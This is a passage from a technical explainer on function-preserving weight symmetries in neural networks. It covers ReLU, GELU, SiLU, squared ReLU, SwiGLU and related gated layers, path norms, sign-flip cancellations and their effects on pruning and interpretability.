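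Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use the vector Φ of all path products to compare networks. Let θ and θ′ be two sets of weights and biases in which no entry has opposite signs. They prove that the corresponding outputs f_θ(x) and f_θ′(x) satisfy

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ′(x)‖₁ ≤ max(1, ‖x‖_∞) × ‖Φ(θ) − Φ(θ′)‖₁

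Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in x. The condition on signs is necessary because, without it, the bound would be zero for a unit and its fully negated copy, which have the same products but compute different functions.

Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of paths in ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 12 million weights, at around 10⁵³. That is too many products to list, but the sum of their absolute values, called the path norm, is easy to compute. For a network of fully connected layers, we can replace every weight and bias with its absolute value, set every input to 1 and add up the outputs. For the example unit this gives 2 × (3 + 4 + 10) = 34, which equals 6 + 8 + 20. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to networks with skip connections and pooling, but not to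 attention, so the method applies to a ReLU MLP block inside a transformer but not to the whole transformer.

A more common way to measure a network's size is to multiply the norms of its layers, but this product can be misleading. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, while another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. Without biases, the network always outputs zero, and its path norm is zero. But the largest absolute row sum is 1,000 in each layer, so the product of these norms is a million.

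The path norm is invariant to rescaling, but that does not make it a good predictor of performance. Gonon and colleagues used it to bound how much worse a standard ResNet-18 would do on new images than on its training images, and the bound was roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large.

The path norm has been more useful for pruning. In their 2024 paper, Gonon and colleagues score each weight by multiplying the weights along every path through it and adding up the absolute values of these products. In the example, the two incoming weights score 6 and 8, the bias 20 and the outgoing weight 34, and rescaling the neuron doesn't change these scores. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, deleted 40% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training and trained the network again. Pruning by path score and pruning by magnitude led to similar accuracy.

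They then repeated the test with a random rescaling just before the deletion. Accuracy fell sharply with magnitude pruning but did not change with path scores. Since retraining started from the earlier weights in every case, the drop came from the choice of weights to delete. The result shows that magnitude pruning relies on training to leave the units at comparable scales. It does not count against magnitude pruning in normal use, because ordinary training does not apply random rescalings.

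### Squared ReLU

For squared ReLU, μ = λ², so λ = 1/5 raises the example unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 50. The direction and offset are still invariant, but the strength is now ‖w‖²u, which is 50 here. Rescaling now changes the matrix uwᵀ, in this case from (6, 8) to (30, 40), but leaves the products u_k w_i w_j unchanged. You still can't tell from these products which side is active, because negating w and b switches the side without changing them.

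Path products change in a similar way. For a path through two squared-ReLU units with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the invariant is w₁⁴w₂²w₃. A standard transformer MLP block has only one hidden layer, so the simpler λ² rule is enough.

*ParGLU* (2026) describes squared ReLU as an alternative to gated layers such as SwiGLU. A squared ReLU layer needs one matrix before the activation instead of two, so its hidden layer can be wider with the same number of weights. NVIDIA uses squared ReLU in current language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) specifies it for the model's mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small MLPs (experts) and use only a few of them for each token. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, one of the models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), starts from Nano's weights and keeps its architecture, so it has the same activation. The larger Nemotron 3 Super scales up Nano's design,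 and the 550-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same architecture as Super, so both probably use squared ReLU too.

Each mixture-of-experts layer in Lightning has 128 routed experts with 1,856 hidden units each, for a total of 237,568 units whose scales can vary independently. Each unit has 2,688 incoming and 2,688 outgoing weights, so its scale accounts for one dimension out of 5,376. The Nemotron models have no biases in their linear layers, so β is zero and every unit's hyperplane passes through the origin.

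*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the incoming and outgoing weights of some hidden units in the experts both shrank towards zero during training. Small incoming weights alone would not show that a unit contributes little to the output, because large outgoing weights could compensate. When both are small, the invariant ‖w‖²u is small too, so these units do contribute little.

Limits on activation size, however, depend on the scale. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that squared activations amplify unusually large values in a small language model. Capping squared-ReLU activations at 50 removed these spikes without hurting performance, while a cap of 15 did worse. Without a cap, rescaling a unit could move its activations above or below either threshold without changing the network's function. With a cap of 50, the activation is min(50, max(0, z)²), which is not positively homogeneous. The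 only rescaling it allows is λ = 1, so each unit's scale now affects what the network computes.

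## Why does GELU allow only reordering, and where do sign flips come in?

A cap on squared ReLU gives every hidden unit a fixed scale. GELU and SiLU units have a fixed scale without any cap, because both functions bend gradually over a region of definite width, whereas ReLU has a sharp corner with no width at all. Each function is z multiplied by another function that rises from 0 to 1:

GELU(z) = zΦ(z) and SiLU(z) = z s(z)

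Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1) is below z, and s is the sigmoid. ReLU has the same form, zH(z), where H jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

### Why the scale is fixed

Rescaling a GELU unit by λ works only if GELU(λz) = μGELU(z) for every z. Godfrey and colleagues divide both sides by λz, for non-zero z, to get

Φ(λz) = cΦ(z), with c = μ/λ

Since Φ is always positive, c is positive. The right-hand side therefore increases with z, so the left-hand side must too, which requires λ to be positive. As z grows without limit, Φ(λz) and Φ(z) both tend to 1, so c = 1. Then Φ(λz) = Φ(z), and since Φ never takes the same value twice, λ = 1.

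The same proof works for SiLU, because the sigmoid is also positive, strictly increasing and tends to 1. The last step fails for ReLU because H has only two values, so H(λz) = H(z) for every positive λ.

Some software closely approximates Φ with a formula based on tanh. Theiss and colleagues note that JAX, a widely used numerical library, does this by default. The approximation also increases strictly from 0 to 1, so the proof still applies.

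This result agrees with the earlier argument from derivatives at zero, where the first derivative requires μ = λ and the second requires μ = λ², so λ must be 1. Only reordering is left, and this affects methods that rescale weights during training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) periodically rescales pairs of transformer matrices to give both matrices in each pair equal norms. It rescales the two matrices of a ReLU block but not those of a GELU block, where rescaling would change the function.

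### What the norm of a GELU unit determines

The function of a single GELU unit determines ‖w‖, unlike that of a ReLU unit, because this norm sets how sharply the GELU unit switches on. *Loop-μP* (2026) gives the second derivative of GELU as (2 − z²)φ(z), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the normal density. This derivative is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside that range, so it changes sign on two parallel hyperplanes in input space, where w·x + b equals −√2 and √2. These hyperplanes are 2√2/‖w‖ apart, so ‖w‖ can be calculated by locating them from the unit's output.

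If the unit from the ReLU example, with w = (3, 4), b = 10 and u = 2, uses GELU instead, its two hyperplanes are about 0.57 apart, because w has norm 5. Rescaling by λ = 1/5 reduces the norm to 1 and increases the distance to 2.83. Far from the bend, the output barely changes. At x = (1, 1), it is 34.00 before rescaling and 33.99 after. But at x = (−1, −2), just on the inactive side, it changes from −0.32 to −0.84. With ReLU, both versions give zero there.

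A GELU unit's weight norms therefore carry information that a ReLU unit's do not. A GELU unit with a larger ‖w‖ switches on over a narrower band of inputs.

### How nearly GELU can be rescaled

GELU and ReLU have similar graphs, so a rescaling that is exact for ReLU might still be a good approximation for GELU. Godfrey and colleagues measured the error with

ξ(λ) = √E[(GELU(λX) − λGELU(X))²]

where X is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average over X. They chose this distribution because the values that enter an activation function are often roughly standard normal, especially after batch normalisation, a step that standardises each unit's values. Using 100,000 samples of X, they found that ξ(λ) approaches a straight line as λ grows. The slope of this line is

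√E[X²(H(X) − Φ(X))²] ≈ 0.127

H appears here because Φ(λX) approaches a step function as λ grows.

Because the outgoing weights are divided by λ, the error in the unit's contribution is ξ(λ)/λ times its original outgoing weight. As λ grows, this error levels off at 0.127 times that weight. The root-mean-square value of GELU(X) is about 0.65, so even an enormous λ causes an error of only about 19% of the unit's typical output. Shrinking a unit causes a larger error. As λ approaches zero, Φ(λX) approaches ½ and ξ(λ)/λ approaches about 0.42, which is 64% of the typical output.

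These percentages depend on the size of the pre-activation z = w·x + b. When |z| is large, GELU is almost the same as ReLU. The gap between them is |z|Φ(−|z|), which for negative z is the size of GELU's output. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) uses a standard bound to show that this gap is smaller than the standard normal density φ(z), so it shrinks very quickly as |z| grows. SiLU approaches ReLU more slowly, with a gap of |z|/(1 + e^|z|).

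| \|z\| | Gap between GELU and ReLU | Gap between SiLU and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| 10 | below 10⁻²² | 0.0005 |

The gap is never more than about 0.17 for GELU or 0.28 for SiLU. This limits the damage from enlarging a unit. Write g(z) for the gap, so that GELU(z) = ReLU(z) − g(z). Because ReLU rescales exactly, the error after compensation is

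GELU(λz)/λ − GELU(z) = g(z) − g(λz)/λ

For λ ≥ 1, both terms on the right lie between 0 and 0.17, so the error is at most 0.17 however large z is. If the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the limiting error for large λ falls from 19% of the unit's typical output to about 0.7%. So units with large pre-activations can be approximately rescaled, as long as λ does not shrink the pre-activations back into the range where GELU is noticeably curved.

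Units with very small pre-activations also allow approximate rescaling, because GELU(z) is close to z/2 near zero and a linear function permits any rescaling. So if nearly all of a GELU unit's pre-activations are very large or very small, its norm is hard to infer from outputs on real data, even though the exact function determines it. Rescaling still cannot, even approximately, turn a unit that is nearly linear on the data into one that behaves like ReLU.

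### Flipping several units at once

The proof above rules out λ = −1, but GELU has a property that makes some sign changes possible. Since Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1,

GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = zΦ(z) + zΦ(−z) = z

ReLU satisfies the same identity, and so does SiLU, because s(z) + s(−z) = 1. From here on, σ stands for any of the three.

The identity means that σ(z) is z/2 plus an even function e(z), one with e(−z) = e(z). For ReLU, e(z) is |z|/2. For GELU it is z(Φ(z) − ½), and for SiLU it is (z/2) tanh(z/2). With z_i = w_i·x + b_i, the output of a layer becomes

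y = [u_1 e(z_1) + … + u_n e(z_n)] + ½[u_1 z_1 + … + u_n z_n]

To flip unit i, negate w_i and b_i and keep u_i. This changes z_i to −z_i, which leaves the first bracket alone and reverses the sign of one term in the second. The output changes by −u_i z_i, a linear function of x plus a constant. Flipping one unit therefore changes the output unless its weights are trivial, but several flips can cancel. The condition is that, summed over the flipped units,

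the matrices u_i w_iᵀ add up to zero, and so do the vectors u_i b_i

If the layer has an output bias, only the first half of this condition is needed, since the bias can absorb a constant.

The simplest example has one input z and two hidden units:

f(z) = 2σ(z) − σ(2z)

The incoming weights are 1 and 2, and the outgoing weights are 2 and −1. The products of incoming and outgoing weights are 2 and −2, which add up to zero. Flipping both units gives

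2σ(−z) − σ(−2z) = 2(σ(z) − z) − (σ(2z) − 2z) = 2σ(z) − σ(2z)

so the function stays the same. For GELU, f is about −0.27 at both z = 1 and z = −1. No reordering turns the incoming weights 1 and 2 into −1 and −2, so this is a function-preserving change outside the intertwiner group.

With ReLU, f is zero everywhere, because σ(2z) = 2σ(z), and an example without redundant units takes a little more work. Theiss and colleagues use

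σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1)

which for ReLU is a tent that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The tent has three corners and each ReLU unit can supply only one, so no smaller network can compute it. Flipping all three units leaves it unchanged, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the weights and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the biases.

*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) has an example with two inputs:

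σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

All three outgoing weights are 1, and the incoming weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), sum to zero. The biases sum to −4, so flipping all three units changes the output only by a constant, and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 cancels it.

Intertwiners exclude these changes because they allow only a linear map after σ, while the identity σ(−z) = σ(z) − z also requires z, which the next layer does not receive. Shahverdi and colleagues list this identity as one of the obstacles to identifying a network's weights from its function, for both GELU and ReLU.

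### How often can flips cancel?

For weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that any set of flips cancels is zero. If the incoming weight vectors of the flipped units are linearly independent, the condition holds only if all their outgoing weights are zero. If they are dependent, the outgoing weights still have to satisfy exact equations. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses a similar argument for deep networks, where flipping units in the last hidden layer would add a linear term to the output. This term cannot vanish if the weight matrices meet a condition on their ranks, which most networks in the paper's setting do.

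Networks with spare units are different. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, trained large "student" networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" in order to recover the teacher's weights. They observed that two opposite units can form an exact linear function:

aσ(z) − aσ(−z) = az

Groups of spare units can therefore supply the linear term that is lost when another unit's sign is flipped. A student can learn −w and −b where the teacher has w and b, and still compute the same function. Martinelli and colleagues called this a covert symmetry and concluded that a GELU unit's incoming weights can be recovered from a perfect student only up to sign. Their method compares several students and keeps the weight vectors that recur. It reconstructed trained teacher networks using less than 10% more hidden units per layer than the teachers had.

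The identity is common among activation functions. Theiss and colleagues examined all 21 functions of one variable in JAX's neural network module. Besides the identity function, nine are the sum of an even function and a linear one, including softplus, log(1 + eᶻ). ReLU6, which caps ReLU at 6, and Mish, a smooth function similar to SiLU, are not. Squared ReLU, which is not on their list, has a quadratic counterpart:

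max(0, z)² + max(0, −z)² = z²

Negating w, b and u in a squared ReLU unit changes the output by −uz². Flipping several units this way preserves the function if their −uz² terms sum to zero.

### Flips for tanh and the sigmoid

A tanh unit can flip on its own, through the intertwiner λ = −1, which negates its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights:

3 tanh(2x + 1) = −3 tanh(−2x − 1)

A layer of n tanh units therefore has 2ⁿ choices of sign and n! orderings, so a layer with two distinct units has eight versions.

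For a sigmoid unit, the same change leaves a constant, here 3, for the output bias to absorb:

3s(2x + 1) = 3 − 3s(−2x − 1)

A sigmoid layer with an output bias therefore has as many weight symmetries as a tanh layer, even though its only intertwiners are permutations. Since s(z) = ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), halving a sigmoid unit's bias and all its weights, then adjusting the output bias, turns it into a tanh unit.

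The table shows which weights to negate in each case and what the layer must then add back to restore its output.

| Activation | Weights to negate | Term to add back | When the flip works |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | w, b and u | none | always |
| Sigmoid | w, b and u | u | when there is an output bias |
| ReLU, GELU, SiLU | w and b | u(w·x + b) | when the terms cancel across the flipped units |

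Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, built a theory of equivalent networks on relations in which copies of the activation add up to a constant, as with tanh and the sigmoid. The theory does not cover relations that add up to a linear function, such as the one for GELU.

### Why a skip connection does not absorb the linear term

A transformer adds the input of each MLP block to its output. Ignoring normalisation, the result is

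x + W_out σ(W_in x + b)

In a standard transformer, the skip connection can't absorb the linear term from a sign flip, even though it already carries a linear function of x. To compensate for flipping unit i, it would have to carry x + u_i(w_i·x) instead of x, which means changing its matrix from I to I + u_i w_iᵀ, but the architecture fixes this matrix at I. Later layers receive only the sum of the skip connection and the MLP output, without a separate copy of x from which to rebuild the missing term.

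If the skip connection had a trainable matrix S, so that the block computed Sx + W_out σ(W_in x + b) plus an output bias, every unit could flip sign independently, because adding u_i w_iᵀ to S and u_i b_i to the output bias would exactly compensate for the flip, whatever the weights. Such a GELU layer would have 2ⁿ choices of sign, like a tanh layer.

Normalisation creates a further obstacle in most transformers. The MLP block usually receives a normalised copy of x, while the skip connection carries x itself. A flip leaves a term that is linear in the normalised copy but not generally in x, because normalisation divides by a number that varies with x. Even a trainable matrix on the skip connection could not generally reproduce that term unless it also acted on the normalised copy. In a SwiGLU layer, the term is not linear even in the normalised copy, because the layer multiplies the output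 of SiLU by the output of a second linear map.

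## What freedom does SwiGLU have?

SwiGLU is a gated linear unit (GLU) that uses SiLU as its activation. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the GLU in 2017 with a sigmoid activation. In 2020 Shazeer tried other activations in transformer MLP blocks, and SwiGLU did particularly well. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use it.

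With activation σ, a gated layer computes

y = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. W_gate is the gate branch, W_up is the linear branch and W_down is the down-projection. Hidden unit i has three weight vectors: its gate row g_i (row i of W_gate), its linear row u_i (row i of W_up) and its output column d_i (column i of W_down). The letter u therefore no longer stands for the outgoing weights, which are now d. The unit's activation is σ(g_i·x)(u_i·x), and the unit adds this number times d_i to the output.

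Since the activation is proportional to u_i·x, we can multiply u_i by any non-zero number ρ and divide d_i by ρ without changing y. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) makes explicit that ρ may be negative by allowing any invertible diagonal matrix. Most SwiGLU layers have no biases. If a layer has them, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that the linear branch's bias must also be multiplied by ρ, while the gate's bias and the output bias are unchanged.

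### Why the gate can only be reordered

To find out whether any other changes are possible, we need a version of the intertwiner for a function of two vectors. Write p for the input to the gate's activation and q for the output of the linear branch, so that the layer applies σ(p) ⊙ q. An intertwiner is now a pair of matrices A and C in GL_n for which some B in GL_n satisfies

σ(Ap) ⊙ (Cq) = B(σ(p) ⊙ q) for all p and q in ℝⁿ

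Replacing W_gate with AW_gate, W_up with CW_up and W_down with W_down B⁻¹ then preserves the function.

Let t = A_i1 p_1 + … + A_in p_n. Row i of the equation is

σ(t)(C_i1 q_1 + … + C_in q_n) = B_i1 σ(p_1)q_1 + … + B_in σ(p_n)q_n

Both sides are linear in q, and the equation holds for every q, so the coefficients of each q_j must agree:

C_ij σ(t) = B_ij σ(p_j)

Because C is invertible, row i has some non-zero entry C_ij. Dividing by it gives

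σ(t) = μσ(p_j), with μ = B_ij / C_ij

So σ(t) depends only on p_j. If C_ik were also non-zero for some k ≠ j, σ(t) would also depend only on p_k. It would then depend on neither, and since t takes every real value as p varies, σ would be constant. If A_ik were non-zero for some k ≠ j, changing p_k would move t along the whole real line without changing the right-hand side, so σ would again be constant. For a non-constant σ, row i of A and row i of C therefore each have exactly one non-zero entry, both in column j.

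With λ = A_ij, what remains is σ(λp_j) = μσ(p_j), the same scalar equation as for an ungated layer. SiLU satisfies it only for λ = 1 and μ = 1. This gives A = P and B = C = SP, where P is a permutation matrix and S is an invertible diagonal matrix, and the weights change as follows:

- W_gate becomes PW_gate
- W_up becomes SPW_up
- W_down becomes W_down P⁻¹S⁻¹

*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) gives the same combination of reordering and rescaling. The proof above shows that no other pair of matrices works, so we can't rotate the hidden layer. For this reason, *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) bases its training updates for SwiGLU matrices on reordering.

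In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) rules out rescaling the gate row alone because SiLU is not positively homogeneous of degree 1. The scalar equation also rules out rescaling the gate row and the output column together, which a squared-ReLU gate would allow.

### Mixing the two branches

Both branches read the same x, so we could also try to feed each one a mixture of the two. Row i of the equation would then be

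SiLU(a·p + a′·q)(c′·p + c·q) = B_i1 SiLU(p_1)q_1 + … + B_in SiLU(p_n)q_n

Here a, a′, c and c′ are vectors of coefficients, and a′ and c′ contain the mixing coefficients. We assume that the full 2n × 2n matrix acting on p and q together is invertible. Both a′ and c′ turn out to be zero.

Setting p = 0 makes the right-hand side zero, so SiLU(a′·q)(c·q) = 0 for every q. Suppose a′ is not zero. SiLU is zero only at zero, so c·q must be zero for almost every q, which means c = 0. Then c′ cannot be zero, or the change would not be invertible. Now fix a p for which c′·p is not zero and let q vary. The left-hand side is nonlinear in q because SiLU is nonlinear, but the right-hand side is linear in q. This is a contradiction, so a′ = 0.

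Setting q = 0 now gives SiLU(a·p)(c′·p) = 0 for every p. Since a′ = 0, invertibility requires a to be non-zero, so c′ = 0. Mixing the two branches therefore gives no extra freedom for SiLU, and the same argument works for GELU. The argument fails for a gate with no activation, where the two branches can be swapped.

Sign flips of the gate can still cancel for particular weights, as they do in GELU layers. Because SiLU(−z) = SiLU(z) − z, negating g changes a unit's contribution by −(g·x)(u·x)d, which is quadratic in x. Consider the two-unit layer

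y = x₂ SiLU(x₁) − x₁ SiLU(x₂)

Negating both gate rows changes the first term by −x₁x₂ and the second by +x₁x₂, so y stays the same. As with GELU, such cancellations have probability zero for randomly drawn weights.

### What one unit's function determines

Let duᵀ be the matrix whose entry in row k and column j is d_k u_j. It has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Since (u·x)d = (duᵀ)x, a SwiGLU unit computes

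f(x) = SiLU(g·x)(duᵀ)x

Rescaling changes neither g nor duᵀ. Conversely, unless f is zero everywhere, it determines both. Writing SiLU(z) as z s(z), where s is the sigmoid, we get

f(x) = (g·x) s(g·x)(duᵀ)x and f(−x) = (g·x) s(−g·x)(duᵀ)x

The ratio s(z)/s(−z) equals eᶻ, so f(x) is e^(g·x) times f(−x). The logarithm of that factor gives g·x for almost every x, and therefore g. Dividing f(x) by SiLU(g·x) then determines duᵀ. Any non-zero row of duᵀ is a multiple of u and any non-zero column is a multiple of d, so only the factor ρ is undetermined.

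In a ReLU layer, the products of incoming and outgoing weights leave one sign unknown, and that sign affects the function. In SwiGLU, the products of u and d also leave one sign unknown, but it doesn't affect the function because negating both u and d leaves the output unchanged.

For example, let g = (1, 0), u = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3). The rows of duᵀ are (12, 16) and (9, 12). At x = (1, 1), SiLU(g·x) = SiLU(1) is about 0.731 and u·x is 7, so the activation is 5.12 and the unit adds (20.47, 15.35) to the output. With ρ = −2, u becomes (−6, −8) and d becomes (−2, −1.5). The activation changes to −10.23, but duᵀ and the output stay the same. At x = (−1, −1), the unit adds (7.53, 5.65). Dividing 20.47 by 7.53 gives about 2.718, or e, and its natural log is 1, the value of g·x at the first point.

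Doubling the gate row instead multiplies the activation by 2.41 at (1, 1) but by 0.89 at (−1, −1), so no single change to d can correct both.

Given these invariants, a unit's ‖g‖ is meaningful on its own, as for a GELU unit, but ‖u‖ and ‖d‖ are meaningful only as a product, as for a ReLU unit. The sign of an activation is also arbitrary, so the inputs with the largest positive activations for a unit have the largest negative activations for a flipped copy. The correlation between two units' activations therefore keeps its absolute value but may change sign.

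On a computer, most rescalings are approximate because multiplying a stored weight by a number like 3 usually requires rounding. Multiplying by a power of two is normally exact because it changes only the exponent. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* uses this kind of freedom to make weights easier to compress. In its toy example, rescaling by 2 and 4 reduces the six distinct numbers across two 2 × 2 matrices to just 1 and 2, without changing the product of the matrices. Kim found that rescaling SwiGLU weights changes how they train, as it does for ReLU weights.

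*GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch* describes a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 48 layers, each with 128 experts of 768 hidden units, for a total of 4,718,592 units. Each unit has one continuous dimension of rescaling and 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights, so rescaling accounts for about 0.016% of the dimensions of the experts' weight space. As Shirodkar notes, a ReLU layer of the same width has as many rescaling dimensions, but they act on different matrices.

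*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) recovers gated blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by querying the blocks in isolation, with median errors below 1% at high precision.

### Which cosines survive a sign flip

In a transformer, g, u and d are all directions in the residual stream, the vector that skip connections carry from block to block, so we can measure the angles between them. The cosine of an angle does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, so a positive ρ leaves all three cosines unchanged. A negative ρ reverses u and d but not g. In the example, this has the following effect:

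| Cosine | Before the flip | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| u and d | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| g and u | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| g and d | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) used these cosines to classify the hidden units of 12 language models. Because of the symmetry, they kept the sign of cos(u, d) but used only the absolute values of the two cosines that involve g. They counted a cosine as clearly non-zero if its absolute value exceeded 0.5.

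When cos(u, d) is close to 1 and g is roughly orthogonal to both vectors, the unit strengthens the input's component along u as long as the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze call this conditional enrichment. When cos(u, d) is close to −1, the unit weakens that component instead, which they call conditional depletion.

In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of units had an output column clearly aligned with the gate row or the linear row, in either direction. The share reached 50% in some early-middle layers. More than 80% of these units performed conditional enrichment. In all 12 models, the median of cos(u, d) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers, so later layers tended more to remove what they read.

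Taking absolute values of cos(g, u) and cos(g, d) discards the sign of their product, which does carry information. A flip reverses both cosines, so their product, 0.48 in the example, does not change. An input that points along g makes the unit add more of g to the residual stream if the product is positive, and reduce g if it is negative.

The cosines can change under symmetries that involve the rest of the network. Many transformers use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Li and Shen show that we can absorb these gains into the next matrix without changing the network's function. This changes g and u but not d. If the gains in the example are 1 and 3, absorbing them turns u into (3, 12) and reduces cos(u, d) from 0.96 to 0.78.

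Gerstner and Schütze ignored the gains, so their figures for many of the models depend on how those models store the gains. But the gains are unlikely to explain the broad pattern, because the two OLMo models in the study have no gains and showed it too. Once the gains are absorbed, rotating the whole residual stream is also a symmetry, but it rotates g, u and d together, so every cosine stays the same.

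### Other gated layers

The proof reduces the gate's freedom to the scalar equation σ(λz) = μσ(z), so we can find the group for other activations by solving the same equation. GEGLU, which replaces SiLU with GELU (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, 2026), has the same group as SwiGLU. So does the original GLU, because the sigmoid also allows only λ = 1.

ReGLU uses ReLU, which allows every positive λ, so we can multiply g by λ and u by ρ, then divide d by λρ, without changing the function. The function determines only the gate's direction g/‖g‖ and the matrix ‖g‖duᵀ, so the length of the gate row is no longer meaningful on its own.

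Swish is SiLU with an adjustable slope β, and ONNX's *SwiGLU*, part of the documentation for a format for exchanging models, defines it as z s(βz). A fixed non-zero slope leaves the gate no freedom to rescale. If each unit learns its own β, we can multiply g by any non-zero λ and divide β by λ:

(λz) s((β/λ)λz) = λ z s(βz)

Dividing d by λ restores the output. When β is not zero, the unit is a SwiGLU unit with gate row βg and matrix duᵀ/β, so the learned slope β adds a parameter but no new functions. When β = 0, the gate becomes linear.

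The gated tanh unit, which *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) surveys, applies tanh to the branch that the other designs leave linear. This leaves sign flips as the only rescaling symmetry, as in an ordinary tanh layer.

| Layer | Gate factor λ | Factor ρ on the other branch | Continuous dimensions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, GEGLU, GLU | 1 | every ρ ≠ 0 | 1 |
| ReGLU | every λ > 0 | every ρ ≠ 0 | 2 |
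| Swish gate with a learned slope per unit | every λ ≠ 0, with β divided by λ | every ρ ≠ 0 | 2 |
| Gated tanh unit | 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 |

### Clamps and added constants

Some recent models modify the linear branch in ways that fix its scale, probably for numerical reasons. When g·x and u·x are both large, a SwiGLU activation grows like their product, and *PowLU* (2026) reports that the resulting outliers can exceed the range of low-precision number formats. Choosing a small ρ would shrink a unit's activations but leave the ratio of its largest activation to its typical one unchanged.

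OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the SwiGLU in these two open-weight models as unconventional, with clamping and a residual connection. LLM Compressor's documentation, *gpt oss*, gives the formula. The linear branch outputs v = u·x + b, where b is its bias. The layer clamps v to the range from −7 to 7, adds 1 and multiplies the result by the gate.

The added 1 alone would not remove the freedom, because the bias can compensate. Replacing u with ρu and b with ρ(b + 1) − 1 multiplies v + 1 by ρ. Without this bias, the constant would force ρ = 1. The clamp alone would still allow sign flips, because its range is symmetric about zero. Together, the clamp and the constant produce values from −6 to 8. Multiplying this range by any number other than 1 changes it, so if a unit's inputs can reach both limits, its scale and sign are fixed.

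According to NVIDIA's *gpt oss*, the smaller gpt-oss model has 24 layers, each with 32 experts of 2,880 hidden units. With a plain SwiGLU, the model would have 2,211,840 continuous dimensions of rescaling, one per hidden unit. vLLM's *swiglu oai*, which documents code for running MiniMax M3, describes a function called SwiGLU-OAI that has a slope, another constant and an optional limit. Rescaling is therefore probably restricted in a similar way in MiniMax M3.

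Some freedom to rescale can remain, at least approximately, on real data. Suppose v stays between −3 and 3 on that data. Doubling v + 1 changes v to 2v + 1, which lies between −5 and 7, so the clamp still has no effect. Halving d then restores the output on all of that data, although the original and rescaled units differ on inputs that reach the clamp.

A smooth cap has a similar effect but keeps the sign flip. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests a design modelled on Kimi K3 that replaces v with 25 tanh(v/25) and also caps the gate. As in the gated tanh unit, ρ can only be 1 or −1. For |v| up to 5, the cap changes v by at most 1.3%, so moderate rescaling is still nearly harmless in that range. In a matched pair of 393-million-parameter models, the capped model scored 34.88% on one benchmark, against 34.15% for the uncapped model, and 24.46%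 against 25.87% on another. Each model was trained only once, and the differences are small and in opposite directions, so they don't clearly show whether the caps help or hurt.

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) removes the reordering symmetry with FiGLU, an activation that multiplies z by the sigmoid of Fz, where F is a random matrix that stays fixed during training. Each unit's gate then depends on a fixed mixture of the units. With probability 1, no reordering or rescaling of the units before this activation can be undone by a reordering or rescaling after it. SwiGLU keeps its reordering symmetry because its gate matrix is made of ordinary weights, so we can reorder its rows along with the other weights.

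## Why can quadratic and polynomial networks have larger symmetry groups?

For the power functions σ(z) = z^r, where r is a whole number of at least 2, σ(λz) = μσ(z) holds for every non-zero λ, with μ = λ^r. Every monomial matrix is therefore an intertwiner, so the intertwiner group is the largest possible under the monomial theorem.

For almost any choice of weights, a quadratic network with one output and at least two hidden units has weight changes that preserve its function but do more than reorder and rescale its units. The networks below have no biases unless stated otherwise.

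### Rotating a sum of squares

With r = 2, n hidden units and one output, the network computes

f(x) = a₁(w₁·x)² + … + a_n(w_n·x)²

Suppose that no output weight a_i is zero. Multiplying w_i by √|a_i| turns a_i into 1 or −1. Let J be the diagonal matrix of these signs, and let W have the rescaled incoming weights as its rows. Then

f(x) = xᵀWᵀJWx

If a matrix Q satisfies QᵀJQ = J, replacing W with QW leaves the function unchanged, because (QW)ᵀJ(QW) = WᵀQᵀJQW = WᵀJW.

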